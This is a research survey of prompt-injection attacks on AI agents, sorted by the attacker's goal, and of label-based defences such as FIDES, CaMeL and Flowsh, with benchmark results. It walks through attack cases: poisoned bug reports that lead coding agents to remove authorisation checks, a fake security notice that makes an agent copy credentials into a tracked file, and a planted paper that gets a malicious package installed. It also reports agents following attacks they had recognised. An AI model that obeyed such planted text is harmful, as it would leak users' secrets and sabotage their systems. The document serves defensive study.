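Even a good detection rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can buy the same scanner. Suppose it catches 95% of the hostile files that an attacker might write. The attacker can make 60 different versions and test them privately. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the scanner, the chance that at least one does is

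1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A diode hides what happens on the high side, but an attacker can still test files against the same filters elsewhere and send only a version that worked. Agencies can make this harder by keeping their choice of filters secret. A policy that removes every macro also makes it harder, because rewriting the macro doesn't help. The attacker instead needs a flaw in the CDR software or a type of content that the policy permits.

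Damage to good files can weaken security as well as annoy users. Suppose a network imports 250,000 files a year, of which five are hostile, and its filter stops 99% of hostile files but spoils 1% of good ones. On average, one hostile file gets through every 20 years, while staff deal with about ten spoiled files every working day. They will soon ask for a way around the filter. If 1% of all files, hostile and harmless alike, start to bypass it, the share of hostile files that get in becomes

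0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%.

The network now admits a hostile file about once every ten years, so a small exemption has doubled the risk. The effect could be much worse in practice, because the files most likely to need an exemption are complicated ones with macros and embedded objects, which are also the ones an attacker would choose.

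## Experiments that attack AI agents, sorted by the attacker's goal

Text that has passed through a filter can still mislead a human analyst, and an AI agent may obey it. Researchers therefore test agents by planting instructions in web pages, files and messages and counting how often the attack works. A few of these tests sort the results by the attacker's goal, so we can check whether attempts to steal secrets succeed less often than attempts to cause damage.

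### An agent that can read but not send

An agent that can read the web but can't send anything out is like a secret network behind a diode that only lets data in. Hostile pages can reach the agent, but it has no link for sending secrets out.

Such an agent is harder to build than it sounds, because reading a live web page means sending a request that contains the page's address. A planted instruction could get the agent to request an address on the attacker's website that ends with a password. The attacker would then find the password in the website's logs.

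Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is meant to block this route. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Willison (2026) noted in June that the setting had begun to reach personal accounts.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that with this setting on, planted instructions can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. The setting is meant only to stop the last step of a data theft, when the data is sent to the attacker. OpenAI does not guarantee even that, partly because connected apps may still send data out. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

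### A coding agent with no way out

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that sometimes gives customers an error when they download an invoice from its website. The agent can read saved web pages but can't send anything out. An attacker wrote one of those pages, which discusses the same error and recommends a fix that also removes the check that an invoice belongs to the customer asking for it.

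The agent follows the advice and the error disappears. The company's tests pass because none of them checks whether one customer can download another's invoice. A developer glances at the change and puts it on the live website. The attacker, who has an ordinary customer account, can now download everyone's invoices.

The one-way link worked, since the agent never sent the attacker anything. But the hostile page damaged the integrity of the code, which caused a leak only later, on a website that has to answer requests from outside.

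*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar attack on 12 combinations of coding agent and model, with misleading details planted in bug reports instead of web pages. Depending on the combination, a code-analysis program found the attacker's flaw in 71% to 91% of the patches that correctly fixed the reported bug. The researchers then tried to exploit the flaws with a few inputs of their own and succeeded with 10% to 73% of the correct patches, which they treat as a lower bound.

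The attackers revised each bug report up to ten times after seeing the patches it produced. A one-way link would prevent an attacker from seeing a real target's patches, but the attacker can test reports on another copy of the same agent, just as someone can test a hostile file against a virus scanner they bought. Reports written for one model often also worked on others.

A different attack on newer models had no clear effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested hostile advice placed in the file that holds a project's standing instructions for agents. The advice discouraged safety checks but contained no flawed code. The paper tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 36 tasks each. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

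This does not show that newer models would resist the earlier attack, because the two experiments used different attacks as well as different models. The second experiment also ran each task only once per condition, so it could have missed a modest effect. In 18 sessions the agent identified the file as an attack in its reasoning, but in three of those it still wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file.

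Untrusted material can weaken an agent's code even if it contains no instructions. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares the code agents write when the existing code is secure and when it is insecure. In C and C++ projects, the security of the new code differed by an average of 35.4%. The agents could identify the flaw in at least 64.2% of cases, but still copied it.

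### The agent's output is an export path

The comparison with a diode fails because an agent has to send output to somebody. Analysts work inside a secret network, so it can be useful without exporting anything. An agent is useful only if it produces answers, files or actions for somebody, and any of these can carry a secret.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of attack tests, describes an agent that leaked credentials through a file. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, had the task of removing weak cryptography from a software project. The output of its first command included a fake security notice with an instruction to check some cloud credentials. The agent read the credentials, copied them into one of the project's files and went back to its task. The project's version-control system tracked that file, so the credentials would be copied along with the code, possibly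 to a public website.

An agent's answer can also leak data if the reader isn't allowed to see everything the agent has seen. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests this by giving a model documents from two customers, only one of which the user is allowed to see. The user asks only about the permitted document. The attack succeeds if a secret marker from the blocked document appears in the answer.

An agent could match the confidentiality of a network behind a diode only if its output stayed among people allowed to see everything it has read. OpenAI similarly advises administrators to let apps write data only where no attacker could see the result. The invoice attack would still succeed under this rule, because the company itself wants the agent's output and runs it on a public website.

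### Why file cleaning does not carry over

Removing macros does not remove instructions written in ordinary prose. A gateway that converts a web page to plain text strips out every script and link but leaves in a sentence like "first delete the old settings folder." A language model may treat that sentence as a command, even though it does nothing in a text editor.

A filter can't solve this by deleting every instruction, because people often send agents to the web to find instructions, such as the steps for installing a program. "Run this command as administrator" may be good advice on one page and an attack on another. Telling them apart requires knowing what the user wants and what the command would do.

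Strict formats still help, although most of what agents read is prose. For example, an agent could read the 21-character ship record fairly safely because it has no room for a hostile sentence.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to clean the text an agent read by having a language model rewrite it as neutral facts without commands. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to about 42%, but it made two of the five models more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues had a similar result with rephrased bug reports. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one agent, the share of correct patches that contained the planted flaw fell only from 80% to 76%. A detector of harmful language did no better than guessing because nothing in the reports sounded harmful.

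Nguyen and colleagues had more success when they left the text unchanged and repeatedly reminded the agent to follow only the user's original request. The attack success rate fell to 14.3%, although one model also completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks. Other researchers label text by its source instead of trying to clean it.

Scanning a project for malicious code can also miss an attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes an attacker who edits only a project's documentation, so that an agent installs a package from the wrong source. The project contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. *ImportSnare* (2025) shows altered documentation leading Microsoft's Copilot to recommend a malicious package. Even an assistant with no outbound access could cause the same harm if a developer followed its recommendation.

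### RedTeamCUA

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. It sorted the attacks by whether they targeted confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Each agent worked on a virtual Linux computer connected to private copies of a file-sharing service, a forum and a chat service. The user asked for an ordinary task, such as installing a package using a forum page. The attacker could write only where ordinary users of the site can, such as in a comment. The planted text claimed that the task required another action first.

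There were nine jobs and 24 attacker's goals. The researchers worded each user request in two ways and wrote each attack both as commands and as plain English, which gives 9 × 24 × 2 × 2 = 864 tests. The goals were:

- **Confidentiality (5 goals).** Send the attacker a file, such as a list of contacts, through the website.
- **Integrity (14 goals).** Delete, alter or encrypt a file, or add the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer.
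- **Availability (5 goals).** Fill the disk, overload the processor or stop a service.

These categories describe only the immediate action of an attack. Adding an attacker's login key to the list of accepted keys is an integrity attack, but the attacker could then log in and read every file. Encrypting a file with a password the user doesn't know also counts as an integrity attack here, though it makes the file unavailable too.

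Agents began on the page that held the planted text, so they could not appear to resist the attack just by failing to find the page. They had ten steps to finish. The researchers ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once, which makes the rates higher than those for a single run. A reported 60% could mean an average of 20% to 60% per run, depending on whether the successful attacks worked once or all three times.

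Scripts checked whether each attack succeeded. Separately, GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal, even if it failed.

On the file-sharing service, attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 0% of confidentiality tests, 60% of integrity tests and 35% of availability tests. The agent attempted the attacker's goal in 50%, 64% and 72% of these tests, respectively. The table gives the attack success rate, then the attempt rate, for every agent, and includes confidentiality results from the chat service for comparison.

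| Agent | Confidentiality, file sharing | Integrity, file sharing | Availability, file sharing | Confidentiality, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% / 43% | 49% / 58% | 35% / 65% | 8% / 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% / 50% | 46% / 51% | 38% / 65% | 33% / 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0% / 73% | 91% / 94% | 43% / 80% | 30% / 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 0% / 53% | 51% / 68% | 13% / 68% | 12% / 97% |
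| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 0% / 50% | 60% / 64% | 35% / 72% | 27% / 82% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 0% / 49% | 54% / 59% | 37% / 75% | 22% / 73% |
| Operator, with its safety checks | 0% / 20% | 16% / 19% | 12% / 22% | 3% / 8% |

Operator, an OpenAI agent, asks the user to approve critical actions and pauses when it detects a planted instruction. Its low attack success rates assume that the user always stops the attack at that point. When the user approved everything, the average attack success rate across all tests rose from 8% to 31%.

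### Whether the secrets were really safer

Judging by the attempt rates, most of the gap between the two categories seems to come from agents failing to finish confidentiality attacks, not from agents protecting secrets much better than files. On the file-sharing service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use version completed about 94% of the integrity attacks it attempted. If it had completed the same share of the confidentiality attacks it attempted, attacks would have succeeded in about 47% of the confidentiality tests instead of none. By this estimate, failure to finish accounts for 47 of the 60 percentage points between the two categories, and fewer attempts account for the other 13.

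Some of the 47 points may reflect caution, since an agent that starts an attack and then refuses to finish it also counts as having attempted it. Liao and colleagues mainly attribute them to the number of steps required. Deleting a file takes one command, but to steal a file through a website, an agent has to open it, copy the contents, return to the site and post or upload them, all within the ten-step limit.

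Results from the chat service support this explanation. An agent there could type the stolen text into a conversation that was already open, and every agent leaked something. On that service, six of the seven agents attempted confidentiality attacks more often than integrity attacks, the exception being Operator with its checks on. On the forum, where an agent had to publish a post to leak the text, no confidentiality attack succeeded.

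If weak skills were protecting the secrets, more capable agents should be easier to attack. Liao and colleagues later ran 50 of the tests from start to finish, so agents had to find the planted text themselves. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in half of the tests. In 22 of the other 25, it either never reached the right page or failed to complete the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in these ways only three times, and attacks on it succeeded in 38 of 46 tests, or 83%.

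The rate fell back to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was skilled enough to finish the attacks, but it recognised the planted instruction in all 25 tests where the attack failed. Opus 4.5 had done so in only three. Greater skill therefore seems to have raised the risk before better recognition lowered it.

The published results for these 50 tests are not split by the attacker's goal. The researchers picked tests in which attacks had worked especially well, so the set probably contains few attempts to steal files. The results make it likely that extra steps will protect secrets less as agents improve, but they do not measure how much less.

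### Other tests that separate the goals

Results differ in later experiments on which goal is easiest. *IterInject* (2026) presents a program that keeps revising an attack in response to the agent's behaviour. The paper reports direct harm separately from data theft, and splits theft into extracting the data and sending it out. The model GLM did direct harm in 44.2% of tests, extracted data in 25.0% and sent it in 22.7%. Most of the gap between harm and theft therefore arose when the agent had to get the data, and sending it added little difficulty.

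Attacks on another model, MiniMax, extracted data in 75.0% of tests but sent it in only 44.5%. *IterInject* interprets this difference as selective resistance to outbound actions, which is some evidence that secrets can be safer for reasons other than an agent's lack of skill. But the protection varies a lot between models, and DeepSeek extracted the data every time and sent it in 89.8% of tests.

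*Divide and Inject* (2026) found the opposite order in one setting. Its attack splits an instruction into fragments that the agent must reassemble. The attack succeeded most often, in 79.4% of tests, when the goal was to steal data from an email account. Attacks that removed data succeeded in 73.0% of tests on the code-hosting site GitHub but only 54.0% on the chat service Slack. Like the chat results in RedTeamCUA, the email result suggests that theft is easy when the agent's job already includes sending messages.

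Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) has only four scenarios for each type of attack, so one unusual scenario makes up a quarter of the result for its type.

INFUSE is larger, with 56 attacks, 11 of them designed to steal data. The other 45 are designed to corrupt data or systems, gain extra permissions or install untrusted software. Across 19 models, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, according to a language model that judged the records. GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of tests and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of those attacks.

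### Why the success rates differ so much

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable. But in RedTeamCUA's 50 tests, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 83%.

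Most of this difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. The competition counted every participant's failed attempts, while RedTeamCUA used 50 tests in which similar attacks had already worked on other agents. The competition also required attackers to hide the attack from the user. A success rate of 0.5% per attempt is not very reassuring, because attackers can try again. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

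The program around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in one simple agent program, only 22% also worked in Claude Code or Codex. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) warns against relying on a single benchmark, because a defence that does well on one may not cover other kinds of attack. It is therefore safer to compare attackers' goals within one experiment than to compare a theft rate from one experiment with a sabotage rate from another.

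The competition's published rates are grouped by type of agent, not by the attacker's goal. They were 4.8% for agents that use tools such as email, 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents.

Researchers may also study theft more often because it is easier to score. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests only exfiltration, which it calls the most prevalent and measurable threat to coding agents. A script can plant a known secret and check whether it reaches a fake server. There is no equally simple test for a subtle flaw in a patch or an important omission from a summary.

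The claim about prevalence is harder to support, at least for the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 13 instructions planted on websites to steal data and 157 to make an agent run commands. Those figures do not cover code repositories or private email, where theft may be more common.

Attacks that alter a system can be hard to score even when researchers know what to look for. In INFUSE, the language-model judge and the automatic checks disagreed on 10.8% of the records. In about three-quarters of these disagreements, the judge flagged an attack and the checks did not. Usually the agent had begun to act on the planted instruction but had not produced the result that the checks tested for.

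Some harmful results look almost normal. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. An instruction planted in a marketing message causes the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, without sending any data to the attacker.

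## Experiments that enforce secrecy and integrity rules on AI agents

Even an agent that recognises most planted instructions will follow some of them. Several research groups have therefore stopped relying on the model to resist and instead put ordinary software between the model and its tools. The software labels everything the agent reads by secrecy and trust, and blocks any action the labels don't permit. As with a data diode, the protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

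### How FIDES labels data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Every piece of data in it carries a label with two parts: T or U, for trusted or untrusted, and the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both items may read the result. For example, with four people A, B, C and D,

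(T, {A, B, C}) combined with (U, {B, C, D}) gives (U, {B, C}).

The simplest version of the system works in a loop:

1. The user's request starts the conversation. Its label is normally trusted and public.
2. The model reads the conversation and proposes a tool call. The software can't tell which parts of the conversation influenced the model, so it gives the call the combined label of everything in it.
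3. The software checks the call against the policy for that tool. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run.
4. If the check passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.
5. The result joins the conversation and its label is combined with the conversation's label.

One untrusted web page therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted from then on, as under Biba's low-water mark.

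### The two rules

A tool call consists of a choice of tool, f, and arguments a₁ to aₙ. I(x) is the trust part of a label, and S(x) is the label's set of permitted readers.

The integrity rule covers consequential actions, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. It permits the call only if

I(f) = I(a₁) = … = I(aₙ) = T.

In words, no untrusted data may have influenced either the decision to use the tool or the values passed to it.

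The secrecy rule covers calls that send data. If the call would send a to a set of recipients R, the rule permits it only if

R ⊆ S(a).

In words, everyone who would receive the data must already have permission to read it.

Costa and colleagues note that the secrecy rule alone does not prevent prompt injection, because untrusted text can still influence which tools the agent calls. The rule does limit the damage, since the agent can't send data to anyone not permitted to read it. An inward diode similarly lets harmful input in but stops data from leaving. Both controls restrict where data can go, so neither requires checking whether a document is deceptive. But a diode blocks all outbound data, while the secrecy rule works only if someone has listed the permitted readers correctly.

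The formal guarantee for secrets is also weaker than noninterference. It covers data the agent passes along directly, but an observer who sees the sequence of tool calls might still infer something about the secrets from the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because full noninterference would in effect ban public-facing tools as soon as an agent might have read a secret.

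### One email under each rule

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address.

Suppose the user and the manager are both allowed to read the project emails, and the attacker's email is public. Once the agent has read all the emails, the conversation's label is (U, {user, manager}). The table shows what happens to the attacker's request, some variations on it, and two legitimate requests.

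| What the agent tries to do | Neither rule | Secrecy rule alone | Integrity rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the top email to the attacker | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete the top email, because the planted text says to | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send the manager a false summary that the attacker wrote | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
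| Send the manager an honest summary | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| In a new conversation with only trusted data, send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

The secrecy rule alone stops the theft but not the two kinds of damage. The integrity rule alone stops all three attacks, but it also blocks the honest summary, because both summaries come from a conversation that contains the attacker's email.

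The last row is the only one where the integrity rule alone permits an action that the two rules together forbid. The lawyer isn't on the contract's list of readers, but no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it, so the user presumably meant to make an exception. Allowing such an exception is a form of robust declassification.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES recovers many of the honest tasks by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool returns data that would lower the conversation's trust level, the software stores the data in a variable and shows only the variable's name to the planner, the model that plans the work. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

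To summarise the emails, the planner calls a second language model that has no tools. The summary goes into another variable, and the planner then calls the mail tool to send that variable to the manager. The emails cannot change the recipient or add a step, because they are never part of the planner's input.

This requires a looser integrity rule, which checks the decision to send and the choice of recipient but allows the message to be untrusted. The rule lets the accurate summary through, but it can also let through a false one. An attacker could, for instance, send an email instructing the second model to write an empty summary. Hiding the text therefore protects the agent's choice of actions better than it protects the content of its messages.

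The software hides only the fields that need to be hidden. In a list of bank transactions, for example, it can show the planner the dates and amounts but hide the descriptions, which strangers can write.

### Why a yes-or-no answer carries one bit

Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner's next step depends on whether the emails contain a request, but reading them would expose it to any planted instructions.

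FIDES lets the planner ask the second model a question whose answer must be "true" or "false". The software enforces this format while the model generates its answer, so even a model that an attacker has completely fooled can't return a sentence. The planner reads the answer. If it is "true", the planner has the second model extract the meeting's details into a variable, then passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

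The attacker can make the answer true or false, which is one bit of influence over the plan. If the planner asks k such questions and sees nothing else that is untrusted, the answers can take at most

2ᵏ

combinations, so the attacker can steer the agent into at most that many plans. A choice among three listed tasks carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. By comparison, 100 characters of letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits, which leaves plenty of room for an instruction.

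A policy can let consequential actions depend on the one-bit answer, which is a small, controlled endorsement. But limiting the attacker's influence to one bit doesn't limit the harm. If the question is "Has the supplier confirmed its new bank account?" and the agent pays when the answer is "true", an attacker who controls that bit can trigger the payment. The limit also applies only to the plan, so the attacker can still write the details of the meeting.

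### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The version they tested left out the restricted answers, so the results don't measure the one-bit method.

With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With the variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still choose to open a variable and continue. With the policy checks on, none succeeded.

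That zero depends partly on what counts as an attack. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after reading the records. Across all the systems they tested, they excluded cases in which the software had blocked the attacker's tool call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack only changed some text. One such text-only attack makes the agent recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES does not try to prevent this, although the text keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could show to the user.

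Costa and colleagues also based the labels on the benchmark's attacks, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A real organisation has no list of the attacks its mailboxes will receive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right, but provides little evidence of how often they would be right.

The policies were looser than "both rules" in the table. A call to send an email had to satisfy only one of the two rules, so a planted instruction could still have made the agent send a false summary to a manager who was allowed to read the emails. Deleting an email, paying money and changing a password required a trusted decision. Only adding people to a calendar event required satisfying both rules.

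The protection was expensive. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without any attack, using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o.

| Simulated account | No protection | Labels and checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

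The simple average completion rate across the four falls from 84% to 61%. About six of the 23 lost percentage points come from the extra work of handling variables, and the other 17 come from the checks. Banking and Slack lose the most because more than 40% of their tasks require the agent to read something before deciding what to do. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the integrity rule forbids untrusted text from controlling the agent.

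### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. A second model, which cannot change the program, interprets emails and web pages as the program runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which values it accepts.

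*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL is meant to cover succeeded. The models had to process about 2.8 times as much text. CaMeL's creators also demonstrated two covert channels in it, one of which leaks information when an attacker triggers an error.

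A fixed plan keeps planted instructions from adding steps, but an attacker can still supply bad data for the planned steps. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, the agent will follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person.

The SPA system works out the labels for the entire plan before any tool runs, and keeps labels on data that the agent saves for later. In the invoice example, it would reject the payment even if the invoice were real, because the account number came from an untrusted document.

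On AgentDojo, turning on these checks cut the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0.0%, a difference of four attacks out of 949. The share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Part of this drop comes from SPA not letting the planner try again after a rejection, a restriction that stops an attacker from exploiting repeated attempts. The fixed plan had already defeated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, so the test could not show much benefit from the labels.

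### Asking a person less often

When a check fails, an agent can ask the user for permission instead of abandoning the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons understated the value of labels because they gave the protected agent no human help and compared it with an unprotected agent whose risky actions would normally need approval. A fairer test counts how many approvals each agent needs.

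Their February 2026 system, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES. It gives the planner the policies, so the planner can look for a way to complete the task without breaking them. The planner must also give a reason before opening a variable.

When the planner must read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text once instead of approving each later action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking for ten separate approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user misses it, the agent will do that one without asking too.

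Prudentia has no matching option to declassify a secret for general use. Kolluri and colleagues preferred to have the user approve each release because whether releasing private data is acceptable depends heavily on the situation. The Australian and New Zealand rules for secret networks also require approval for each export.

With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1%, an agent with labels but no hidden text completed 35.5%, and an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed 19.2 approvals in total across them, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8.

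Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a set of 84 attack tests on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks were easy for a system that hides text, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and could do either without reading what strangers had written.

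### Flowsh and the planted package

FIDES can check a call to a mail tool because the effect of sending mail is known in advance. A command line is harder to check, since one short command may start a program that opens hundreds of files and contacts several servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command line that monitors what each command does instead of predicting it.

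Flowsh runs the command in an isolated environment, records every file it opens and every server it contacts, and adds their labels to the command's label. Changes to files go into a temporary layer and reach the real files only if the policy permits them or the user approves. Flowsh checks network requests before they leave, because a secret can't be taken back once a server has received it. It also stores labels with the files, so an untrusted download is still treated as untrusted when it is used later.

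Kim and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with a confidential project. The attack has four steps:

1. The agent downloads a paper in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to install a package called acme-compare.
2. The agent reads the paper and installs the package, which puts the attacker's code in a protected folder.
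3. The agent runs the package on the confidential design document.
4. The package sends the document to the attacker's server.

The second step is an integrity failure and the fourth is a leak. No secret has left the computer when the package is installed, so a system that checked only for outgoing secrets would not detect the attack until the last step. Flowsh asks the user before changing the protected folder, because the agent has read an untrusted paper. If the user approves, Flowsh still blocks the request to the attacker's server, because the command has now also read a secret.

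Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office and programming tasks and 19 attacks. Eleven attacks tried to overwrite a protected file that would later run as code, and eight tried to send secrets out. They ran each attack three times with GPT-6.2 Sol, under the worst-case assumption that the attacker chose everything the model did once the planted text reached it. The text reached the model in 40 runs with no human approvals, and no attack succeeded. With no restrictions, all 51 attacks that reached the model succeeded.

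They then compared Flowsh with an unrestricted command line that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee safety. Terminal-Bench, the second set in the table, contains 89 command-line tasks.

| | Approvals per completed task, unrestricted | Approvals per completed task, Flowsh | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and programming tasks | 6.7 | 1.2 | 96.1% | 88.2% |
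| Terminal-Bench | 9.7 | 0.4 | 77.5% | 67.8% |

Flowsh cut approval requests by factors of 5.8 and 22.5, but completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. Some of the drop on Terminal-Bench is unrelated to secrecy or trust, because Flowsh stops every program when its command ends and so fails tasks that need a server to keep running.

These figures assume a perfect approver, who refuses everything the attacker caused and allows everything else. But Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and become less attentive as requests accumulate. A person who approved 93% of requests without reading them would let most attacks through, however few requests there were. Flowsh may help by making requests rarer and more informative. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first request concerned the attack itself. However, Kim and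 colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions with it.

The results without approvals show which tasks are hard. The table groups the office and programming runs by the data they require.

| Data the task requires | Completed with approvals | Completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, some of it secret | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
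| Public, some of it untrusted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some secret and some untrusted | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Almost all the trouble came from tasks that mixed secrets with untrusted data, which put the agent in the "secret and untrusted" class at the top of the lattice. Tasks with only one of the two caused no failures. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that splitting a job between two agents, one that reads secrets and one that reads the web, would avoid many approvals. Splitting would not help with a task that has to combine the two, such as comparing a confidential project with published papers.

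### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In June 2026, before Flowsh appeared, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, criticised the evidence for this whole class of defences. Their main objection was that researchers had tested the defences mostly on fixed lists of attacks written before the defences existed. An earlier generation of defences, which trained models to resist planted text or tried to detect it, had looked excellent on such lists. When other researchers designed attacks specifically against 12 of those earlier defences, the attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

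Narisetty and colleagues also found that the newer defences often protect secrets less completely than they control actions. All seven systems they compared control what an agent does, but they rated four as only partly protecting secrets. They rated the other three, including FIDES and CaMeL, as fully covering both. A data diode, by contrast, protects secrets more completely than it controls actions. The difference probably reflects what the designers set out to stop, since many of the agent defences grew out of work on prompt injection, where the obvious remedy is to restrict tool calls.

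One experiment tested Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes the list and updates it as the agent works. The attack tried to get the model to add a harmful action to the list by presenting it as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

Without Progent, a standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of tests. With Progent the rate fell to 4.2%, and the tailored attack did worse still, at 2.6%. This is weak evidence that such defences can withstand an attacker who adapts, for several reasons:

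- The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that resisted every attack on office tasks even without Progent.
- The researchers tried only one tailored attack, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey.
- They did not try to cause harm using only tools that were already on the list.
- Progent doesn't track where data came from, so the result says little about systems that use labels.

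The objection to fixed attacks has since become stronger. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran AgentDojo's 105 Slack attacks on four recent models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. Every attack failed even with the policies turned off, so the test can't show whether a defence gives these models any added protection.

Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case, as Kim and colleagues did. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing small programs. Before each program runs, a type checker verifies that it uses only permitted kinds of operation. During the run, an existing software library tracks secrecy and trust labels. Outside data always goes to a subordinate agent. For the test, the researchers changed the system so that any subordinate agent given an attacker's text received that text as its only instructions.

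| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 523 of 735 | 351 of 735 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 557 of 735 | 312 of 735 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 558 of 735 | 338 of 735 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 494 of 735 | 294 of 735 |

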